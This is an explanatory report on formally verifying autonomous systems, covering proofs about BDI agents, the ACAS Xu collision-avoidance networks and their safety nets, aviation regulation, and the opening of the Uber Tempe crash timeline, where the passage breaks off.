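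Intentions are useful for verification when success depends on something outside the agent's control. In one version of the example, the lifting robot keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. Nobody can prove that the robot will free the person, since the sensors might never report this. But AJPF proved that once the robot believes a person is there, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free.

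### Satellites and cruise control

The satellite software is a harder test because its developers did not originally write it with verification in mind. Each satellite had to take its place in a formation and switch to a second fuel line if a thruster's first line broke. The developers had already tested the software in simulation, using a "gremlin" program that inserted hardware failures, and on physical test rigs. AJPF still found mistakes. For example, the agent had no plan for when a report of a broken thruster arrived after it had aborted a manoeuvre, or for when a repaired thruster broke again. The developers added the missing plans.

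The cruise control example connects an agent to an existing proof about moving cars. Other researchers had proved that a car avoids a collision if it accelerates only when the gap ahead meets a formula. The formula allows for the follower's reaction time and for the car in front braking as hard as it can. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tried to reach the speed limit and followed British rules on overtaking. They proved

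□(A accelerate → B safe)

which means that the agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe. If the belief is correct, the proof about moving cars takes over from there. They also proved that the agent changes lane only when it believes this is safe.

Dennis and colleagues give no state counts for the rescue robot or for these cruise control proofs, but Dennis reports figures for another cruise control property. The satellite times are from runs on a dual-core MacBook.

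| System | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures | If planning and carrying out the plan succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster can fail | The same, if the fault is repairable and changing fuel lines works | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, all three thrusters can fail | If planning succeeds, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
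| Lead satellite in a group | It never believes it has given the left position to two satellites | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Cruise control, arbitrary percepts | Once it has believed it is safe, it always eventually believes again that it is safe or braking | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Cruise control, restricted percepts | The same | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The restricted cruise control proof assumes that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. Since real drivers may break these assumptions, Dennis and her collaborators generated a runtime monitor from the same description of the environment. They then removed the part of the agent that overrode unsafe acceleration by the driver. The changed program still met the property under the restricted assumptions, but not when percepts were arbitrary. When a simulated driver accelerated at a dangerous moment, the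 monitor raised a warning. The monitor can't restore the guarantee, and designers still have to decide whether the car should respond by handing over control, entering a safe mode or only logging the event.

### A limited kind of rationality

These proofs show that an agent doesn't knowingly break certain rules. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report to which Dennis and Fisher contributed, lists a similar idea called active safety, which means that the system takes no action that intentionally leads to an unsafe state. This is a much weaker requirement than choosing the action that best serves the agent's goals. The rescue robot may still search the squares in an inefficient order, and a cruise control system that never accelerated would satisfy the safety rule, like the train whose doors never open. Properties with ◇ rule out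 some of this inaction, but they set no deadline.

The agent's preferences can also be wrong. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) used AJPF to verify a simulated taxi that must choose what to hit when it can't avoid a collision. They proved that it heads for an obstacle labelled as causing low damage if there is one, and otherwise for one labelled moderate. The check explored 25,465 states for a single ride with three fixed obstacles on a grid. But the labels refer to damage to the vehicle, so on a real street a taxi with this rule might hit a pedestrian rather than a wall, and the proof would still be valid.

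The agent's choice can be proved right relative to its beliefs and stated preferences. If the beliefs are false, as they were in the Warsaw airliner's computers, the proof does not protect against a bad outcome. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their guarantees are about "the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

### Explanations generated from plans

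Because a BDI agent chooses plans by testing beliefs, software can turn those tests into an explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this with a goal-plan tree, which shows how an agent can divide each goal into smaller goals and actions. In one example, an agent that wants coffee can use a staff card to get it free from the kitchen, visit a colleague if she is in her office, or buy coffee from a shop. The agent picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen.

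When asked why it fetched its own card, the agent gives six factors: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, only two factors are relevant: it had its own card and preferred to use it. To produce this contrastive explanation, the algorithm removes goals and conditions that the chosen action shares with the alternative. Across 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant as full explanations grew well beyond ten factors.

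The beliefs in such an explanation are faithful, in that the program did test them. The preferences are less certain, because when several options were open, Winikoff's basic method infers that the agent preferred whichever one it chose. In AgentSpeak, a language for BDI agents, the interpreter selects one plan when several are possible, according to *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025). If it took the first plan in the file, explaining the choice as a preference would be a rationalisation. Designers can avoid this by giving each option explicit values, which Winikoff's earlier work allows.

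Winikoff also tested explanations on 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. People who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who received full ones, but neither group trusted them significantly more than people who received no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suspects the explanations were too long or complex. An accident investigator would still want the full explanations.

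Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose building robots for the nuclear industry that can explain their decisions. Their example is a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. All its information passes through a central unit containing a BDI agent and an "Explainer", which records sensor data, beliefs and the events that triggered each plan. If the rover goes to waypoint C instead of B, an operator can ask why. The rover could reply that its sensors indicate an obstacle on the way to B and attach a picture so the operator can check whether the obstacle is there.

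An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go somewhere. The Explainer would make the agent try out the instruction to go there without moving, then report which condition blocked it, such as a minimum distance from the waste drums. Inspectors could use this to test the safety rules before the robot enters the store. Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the system when they published the design, and trying out instructions this way would require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle.

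### How far the method scales

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, interviewed Fisher in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*. He says that high-level rules stay fairly transparent as their number grows, but that "the proof/analysis mechanisms do not scale so well". He thinks verifying very large agents is likely to be infeasible, so he wants to keep the rational agent as small as possible. Asked to compare 100,000 rules with a network of 100,000 nodes, he hopes that a good symbolic language could reduce the rules to 1,000 or even 100.

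The satellite results support his caution. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that a satellite recovers its position when any of its three thrusters can break, but the automaton became too large to construct in a reasonable time, so they limited the proof to failures of one thruster. Each state also takes a lot of computation to generate because the checker runs the real program. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), which covers a rival approach, describes AJPF as particularly slow.

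Engineers can keep the agent small by verifying the other parts separately. Dennis describes a rover with one agent that chooses targets, another that carries out plans, and a route planner that is not a BDI agent. Each part has a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Researchers verified the agents with AJPF and the planner with a different formal method, then used logic to derive properties of the whole rover from the contracts. The contract for the target-choosing agent was only partly verified, because it covers any set of positions and AJPF checked the agent only for particular ones. Farrell and colleagues still regard combining results from different methods as an open problem, partly because it is hard to be sure that the methods are verifying the same property.

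### Adding neural networks and language models

Hand-written plans and simple sensors limit what these agents can do, so researchers have been adding learned components. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) finds such components in every part of the design, from forming beliefs to carrying out actions. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between symbolic and learned systems as a compromise, since symbolic systems are often easier to verify and learned ones usually scale better. They say hybrids still have unsolved reliability problems. When an agent includes a learned component, how much of a proof about the agent still holds depends on what that component is allowed to change.

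The easiest case is a neural network that supplies beliefs. Suppose the rescue robot's sensor is replaced by a network that analyses camera images and reports "human" or "no human". AJPF has already checked both answers at every step, so its two theorems remain true however often the network is wrong. But the proof that the robot finds people also assumes that it sees a person exactly when one is there, and the network's errors can make that assumption false. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar point about runtime monitors, whose validity depends on correctly turning physical and neural states into symbols. Explanations are also limited, because they can trace a decision back to the belief "human" but cannot show why the network reported it.

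Language models can supply much richer information, including beliefs that nobody listed in advance. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes ChatBDI, which combines a language model with Jason, a widely used BDI platform. According to the review, language models should help agents understand complex instructions but may be too slow for real-time use. If software translates the model's text into beliefs from a fixed list, AJPF can still try every combination. But if the model can add any sentence as a belief, the old proof no longer covers all the agent's inputs.

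A model could also choose which goal to pursue. If it must pick from a fixed list, the checker can treat its choice as another unpredictable input, so a rule such as "accelerate only if you believe it is safe" can still hold. Guarantees of progress are easier to break, because a rescue robot that kept receiving new goals might never visit all nine squares.

New plans cause the most trouble for verification, because AJPF checked the agent only with the plans it had at the time. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes letting generative models draft plans but having explicit rules decide whether the agent adopts, continues or revises them. Checks before adoption could include a feasibility test or human approval. Running AJPF again would be the most thorough check, but the half hour it takes is too long for a car that needs a new plan on a motorway.

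An easier solution is to put the safety rule outside the plans, in a filter like the judge that Melo and colleagues propose. If the filter passes on the command to accelerate only when the agent believes the gap is safe, then □(A accelerate → B safe) holds for any plan the language model writes. Dennis and colleagues had already proposed, as future work, agents that check newly learned plans against safety constraints. With such a filter, a log could show which plan the agent adopted, which beliefs it tested and which commands the filter blocked, but not why the language model wrote the plan.

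## An aircraft collision-avoidance system turned into neural networks

A proof about a BDI agent can treat a neural network as one more unpredictable input if the network only supplies beliefs, but the proof has to cover the network if it chooses the action. One of the most popular test cases for proofs that cover the network is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision.

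ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supported as the successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners. TCAS follows hand-written rules, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. It projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines, checks whether they will pass too close, and picks the mildest climb or descent that keeps them far enough apart. By one estimate from simulations, it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and respond to its advice. But it raises many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and engineers find it hard to predict the side effects of changing a rule.

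ACAS X uses a table of numbers instead of these rules. For each situation, the table lists the expected penalty for every possible advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest penalty.

### How engineers calculate the table

The costs come from a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a problem in which someone has to make a series of choices under uncertainty. It has four parts:

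- The states are the situations that can arise. In the horizontal version of ACAS Xu, a state consists of the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the two are no longer at safely different altitudes.
- The actions are the advisories.
- The transition model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. ACAS X assumes that the intruder accelerates at random and that the pilot responds after a random delay.
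- The costs are large for a collision and much smaller for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the aircraft got there. The goal is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Dynamic programming finds it by working backwards from the moment the aircraft meet.

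In a made-up example of the calculation, altitude comes in whole levels and the aircraft collide if they are on the same level when they meet. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and each advisory a penalty of 10. Without an advisory, our aircraft's height relative to the intruder stays the same with probability 0.5, and rises or falls by one level with probability 0.25 each. After an advisory to climb, it rises by one level with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays the same. An advisory to descend works the same way in the other direction.

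One second before the aircraft meet, if both are on the same level, giving no advisory leads to a collision half the time and has an expected cost of 500. Telling the pilot to climb has an expected cost of 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210, so climbing is better and the state's value is 210. We then use the one-second values as the costs of reaching each state when we calculate the two-second values. Two seconds before the meeting, with both aircraft on the same level, climbing has an expected cost of 10 + 0.2 × 210 + 0.8 × 10 = 60.

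| Our height above the intruder | 1 s before: no advisory | 1 s before: climb | 2 s before: no advisory | 2 s before: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 levels | 500 | 210 | 110 | 60 |
| 1 level | 250 | 10 | 57.5 | 12 |
| 2 levels | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |

When the other aircraft is two levels up and two seconds away, the best choice is to wait. Waiting carries some risk, but issuing an advisory now is worse than accepting the chance of needing one later.

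A policy calculated this way is rational by construction, because in every state in the table, no other choice has a lower expected cost. This is a much stronger property than the proofs about BDI agents established. The table also makes decisions fairly easy to trace, because an investigator can look up the cost of each option and recalculate it from the model.

But the policy is optimal only for its costs and its transition model. If an advisory cost 400 in the example, the best choice one second before the meeting, with both aircraft on the same level, would be to issue no advisory. Designers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, alternating between simulations and adjustments to balance safety against unnecessary alerts. An aircraft that follows the optimal policy can also still collide. In the example, this happens 4 per cent of the time when the aircraft start on the same level two seconds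 away. Katz and colleagues show that, in a simplified version of the real policy, the table recommends no advisory in some situations just before a collision because neither climbing nor descending would prevent it.

The software makes two further approximations in flight. The real state usually falls between the table's entries, so the software interpolates. Sensors are also imprecise, so it averages the costs over the states the aircraft might be in, weighted by their probability. This averaging is quick, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best action under uncertainty.

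### Forty-five small networks

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) put the raw output of the calculation at hundreds of gigabytes. After engineers thinned out the horizontal ACAS Xu table by a factor of about 180, it still took up more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table.

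The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and takes five inputs (the distance, two angles and two speeds). It produces a score for each of five advisories: no turn, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

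Each network contains about 13,000 learned numbers, so all 45 contain about 600,000. At four bytes each, these numbers take up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the size of the reduced table.

Training brings the networks' scores close to the table's, but a small error can change which advisory has the lowest score, so the networks may not always choose the optimal advisory that the table would. Nobody can find every such error by reading the learned numbers, so researchers developed ways to prove properties of the networks.

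### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

A neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the results along with a constant. If the sum is positive, the neuron outputs it, and otherwise it outputs 0. This last step is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Consider a network with one input *x* between −1 and 2, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 1)
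y = h₁ − 2h₂

We want to prove that *y* is never more than 1. The simplest method is to bound each neuron separately. h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2 − 2 × 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that *y* never exceeds 1, because it allows h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0 at the same time. That can't happen, because h₁ = 2 requires x = 2, and then h₂ = 1.

Splitting the problem into cases gives an exact answer. Each neuron is either off (outputting 0) or on, and within each case the network is just a linear formula:

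- If x is at most 0, both neurons are off and y = 0.
- If x is between 0 and 1, only the first is on and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is at least 1, both are on and y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is at most 1.

Reluplex, a 2017 tool that researchers applied to the ACAS Xu prototype, can prove claims about a network by combining case splitting with a solver for linear inequalities. It splits a neuron into on and off cases only when it can't settle the question otherwise. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off, which is too many to check one by one. The first verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

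Newer tools avoid many of the splits by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the input. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, over the range from −1 to 2, h₁ is never above the line ⅔(x + 1), and h₂ is never below the line ⅓(x − 1). Therefore

y ≤ ⅔(x + 1) − ⅔(x − 1) = 4/3

The *x* terms cancel, and the bound drops from 2 to 4/3. It still isn't 1, so we split once, at x = 0. On the left, both neurons are off and y = 0. On the right, h₁ is simply *x*, and we can use a steeper lower line for the other neuron, h₂ ≥ ½(x − 1). That gives

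y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1

and the proof is complete with one split. Calculating such bounds layer by layer is called bound propagation. Splitting only the parts where the bound is too loose is called branch and bound.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines the two on graphics processors. The α in its name refers to the slope of a lower line such as ½(x − 1), which the tool adjusts in search of the tightest bound. The β refers to a way of including the conditions that each split adds, such as x ≥ 0, in the bound calculation. In their report on an annual contest between such tools, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe that the best performers are converging on this approach.

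### How hard is verification in general?

Unlike the halting problem, this problem is decidable, since a tool can always check every case. But the number of cases can grow exponentially, and there is good reason to think no method avoids this growth entirely.

A problem is in the class NP if a quick calculation can confirm any "yes" answer, given the right evidence. "Does some input make this network violate the property?" is such a problem, because we can confirm a "yes" by running the network on the offending input. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

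Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in their *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Translating 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, into a network can show why. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If true is 1 and false is 0, the neuron max(0, B − A − C) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. If the network's first output is 1 minus the sum of one such neuron per clause, it reaches 1 only when every clause is true.

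The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the formula. To exclude them, we add two neurons for each variable A and compute max(0, A) − max(0, 2A − 1), which is 0 if A is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these values over all variables. A tool that can determine whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 can therefore solve 3-SAT.

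Until October 2026, this translation also supported the stronger conclusion that verification takes exponential time in the number of neurons in the worst case. This followed from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables, because the translated network grows in proportion to the formula. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so the conclusion no longer follows. Verification is still NP-complete, so a verifier that was fast on every network would still prove that P equals NP. The refutation also doesn't directly provide a faster verifier, because translating a network's arithmetic back into a 3-SAT formula can make the problem much bigger.

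Worst-case difficulty is also a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. The 2025 competition included 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, translated into networks in a similar way, and three tools solved all of them.

### Single outputs and whole flights

The original researchers wrote ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks should have. One is that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network will command a turn. These are open-loop properties, meaning each concerns a single output for a given set of inputs. Testing the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each requires 186 checks. In the 2025 competition, three tools completed all of them within a limit of about two minutes per check. The property held in 139 cases, and the tools found a counterexample in the other 47.

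A network that had all ten properties could still steer an aircraft into a collision. A property that requires a turn doesn't ensure that the turn is early enough, or that the network won't reverse it a few seconds later. Ruling out collisions requires a closed-loop property, which covers how the networks and the moving aircraft affect each other over time.

Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made assumptions that favoured the system:

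- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- Our own aircraft also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and immediately.
- The sensors are perfect.
- The encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, outside the system's range.

A collision here means a near miss, with the aircraft less than 500 feet (152 metres) apart horizontally and no longer separated vertically. Real conditions are harsher, but a system that is unsafe under these assumptions can't be safe in general.

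Following every possible starting position forwards would be a huge task, so Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They also changed the system slightly by rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to a network. To find out what a network does in a grid cell, one then only has to run it once. The method has four steps:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets. With a coarse grid, there were 1,267,200.
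2. For each set, use the equations of motion to calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. Run the networks on every grid cell in that region, and keep only the cells where they would really have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat until no cells are left, which means that this collision can't happen, or until the aircraft are out of range, which means that it can.

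If the rounded system is unsafe, the last step gives a starting point that researchers can try on the original networks without rounding. If the original networks avoid the collision, the researchers make the grid finer and repeat. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, our aircraft is slow and the intruder is fast. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft still collide. In another, the intruder approaches from behind while our aircraft is already moving away from its path, and the system turns our aircraft back into danger. In a third, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder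 jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

Many of the collisions happened when the aircraft using the system was slow and the intruder was fast, so the researchers tried restricting the first aircraft's speed. They proved that, with the rounded system, an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,320 km/h) never collides with an intruder flying at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It applies only to the system with rounding, and only when the aircraft using it flies faster than airliners normally cruise. With the original networks, they again found a collision when the aircraft flew at 950 to 1,000 feet per second.

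Random testing would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters and found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft flew at the same altitude. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. In all the simulated collisions, our aircraft flew at less than 500 km/h, while the backward search found collisions at up to 1,058 km/h.

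### Why the networks can fail

The ACAS X now in the standards keeps its logic in a table, and these networks compressed an early prototype, so the collisions don't show that the current system is unsafe. Compression may also not be the only cause of the collisions. Bak and Tran analysed the networks but not the table behind them, and even an optimal table allows some risk of collision in exchange for fewer alerts.

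This is easy to overlook because designers usually measure safety by comparing the probability of a near miss with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one rightly scores very well on this measure. But a policy that is rational on average can still make an indefensible choice in a particular case, and the tail-chase encounter disproves any claim that the system will never put a safe aircraft in danger.

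Closed-loop verification has since become faster, at least for small problems. Sasaki and colleagues report on tests of a simplified vertical system with nine networks. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below our aircraft, which is already descending, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, took about a fifth of a second or less to settle each version of the problem. If our aircraft is descending at 19.5 feet per second at the start, it stays safe. At 22.5, it stays safe if the pilot responds with medium acceleration, but not if the pilot always picks the worst acceleration the advisory permits. At 25.5 and 28.5, it isn't safe either way. These results cover only a four-foot range of starting altitudes, whereas Bak and Tran tried to cover every encounter.

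### Rounding errors and mistakes in the verifiers

The calculation for the two-neuron network used exact numbers. Computers usually round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, because it rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Different processors may add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

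Rounding can undermine a proof in two ways. A tool may prove that an output never exceeds 1 in exact arithmetic, while the network running on an aircraft produces 1.0000001. Rounding inside the tool can also make its calculated bound slightly too low. Tools can guard against the second problem by always rounding bounds outwards, but to rule out the first they must also account for how the aircraft's computer does arithmetic.

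Kaulen and colleagues ran into the problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once strictly and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of answers counted as wrong rose from 5 to 17 for the tool NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. Some of those proofs may be correct in exact arithmetic, but they have almost no margin. Engineers can add margin to a safety property by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

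Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. The developers of α,β-CROWN contributed 50 problems with hidden counterexamples that standard searches rarely find. Their own tool found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 but wrongly reported 12 of the others as proved, and CORA wrongly reported 18 as proved. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. RATP addressed the same concern on metro line 14 by having a second prover check the rules of the first.

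### How large a network can tools verify?

The 2025 competition gives a good indication of what is possible. The table shows results for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, on some of the problem sets. "Solved" means that the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample within the time limit.

| Networks | Learned numbers | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
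| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Simple image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard its problems are. The tool solved every problem for VGGNet-16, which has 138 million learned numbers, but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems change only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The transformer problems allow small changes to every pixel, and the developers of α,β-CROWN removed the easy ones before contributing the set. Transformers also multiply quantities that both depend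 on the input, and straight lines approximate these products less well than they approximate a ReLU.

The properties are modest. Most of the image problems test whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer after a slight change to one particular picture. Nobody has a formula for "this picture contains a pedestrian", so a verifier can't check whether a network recognises pedestrians in general. ACAS Xu is unusual because its few inputs all have a clear physical meaning.

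The 2026 competition, held in Lisbon, again compared tools by speed and by the size of problem they can handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Sasaki and colleagues (2026) still consider very large networks in real-world use beyond the reach of these methods.

### Keeping a list of the network's mistakes

Because ACAS Xu starts from a table, engineers can also compare the network with every entry and store the entries it gets wrong. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested this design, called a safety net, in August 2026. To choose an advisory, the system first rounds the situation to the nearest table entry. If that entry is one of those stored, the system uses the stored answer. Otherwise, it uses the network's answer. A safety net is a simple design related to the runtime guards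 discussed later.

They built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, one horizontal and one vertical.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the list of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both fit into the memory of current flight computers and produce an advisory in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, while ACAS X needs one per second. Training can use the whole table, because there are no unseen entries on which the network could fail. A better network only shortens the list. Even a very bad one would give correct answers, but its list would be nearly as long as the original table.

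"Correct" here means identical to the table, so if the table's advice leads to a collision, the safety net's advice does too. The match is guaranteed only at the table's entries. Between entries, the original software interpolates between their values, while the safety net rounds to the nearest entry, so the two can give different advice. An earlier version from 2021 proved agreement across continuous regions instead of single points, but only for fixed speeds and for aircraft at the same altitude.

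The simplified systems also leave out much of the real problem. The horizontal system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, or about 220 km/h. Covering the full range of conditions in the ACAS Xu standard would take about 1.2 billion entries per network instead of 53,792, so Christensen and colleagues warn against using the sizes of the simplified systems as estimates for a certified product.

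The rounding could help with closed-loop proofs, though, because a safety net that rounds its inputs behaves like the systems that Bak and Tran can analyse. In one test, they fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, rounded the inputs to the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and proved in about a minute that no collision was possible. A similar analysis of a safety net could show whether the advice it copies from the table keeps aircraft apart.

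A safety net also makes decisions easier to trace. A log can record whether the answer came from the network or from the list. In both cases the advisory matches a table entry, so an investigator can look up the expected costs that justified it without interpreting the network.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Regulators accepted the table version of ACAS X after a long process. A committee of regulators, manufacturers, pilots and others agreed on a standard that includes the decision logic as program code. For ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, developers flew 279 scripted encounters and then tested the system in ordinary operations for nine months. Those tests led to changes in the alerts and the tracking software. Katz and colleagues consider the move from explicit rules to a table of optimised costs a significant step for regulators, and expect neural networks to require new processes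 again.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began to describe such a process in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. It extends the usual development process with steps for managing data, training a model and verifying what the model has learned. According to Christensen and colleagues, applicants should show that a model meets its requirements and behaves stably across all the conditions it is designed for, including rare ones. They should also show how well it will perform on data it has not seen. EASA acknowledges that the mathematical bounds available for performance on unseen data are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. A proposed third issue, still open for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote, extends the guidance from machine learning to AI in general. The FAA has also published initial guidance.

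So far, developers have shown that learned components can fit existing aviation processes only where a failure would have limited consequences. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The examples that Christensen and colleagues cite, such as software that reads runway signs, reach level C. They consider the standard methods insufficient for anything more critical.

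They argue that a safety net meets several of EASA's objectives by design, because engineers have checked every permitted input and no unseen data remains. The argument is convincing for the rounded inputs, but it depends on having a complete table of correct answers small enough to check. A network that recognises runways in camera images has no such table, so its developers have to rely on testing, on proofs about small regions, and on other components that limit the damage when the network is wrong.

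## A fatal road crash and the rules for recording decisions

Self-driving cars, like a network that recognises runways, make decisions that nobody can check against a table of correct answers. When Uber tested self-driving cars on public roads, it relied mainly on a person behind the wheel to limit the damage if the software was wrong. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

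The car kept a detailed log, so investigators could follow its decisions almost to the tenth of a second. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. It sensed its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It could drive itself only on routes that Uber had mapped, and Uber's cars had covered this one about 50,000 times. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on a dry, lit road, about 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crosswalk.

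### How the car lost track of the pedestrian

The software labelled every object it detected as one of four types: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the goal it assigned to that type and from the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. It normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and assumed that they would stay where they were. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians and could measure their movement.

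Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history and treated it as a new object. The software then had only one position for it, which doesn't show which way something is moving.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car and safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | | Driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Car is travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
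| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
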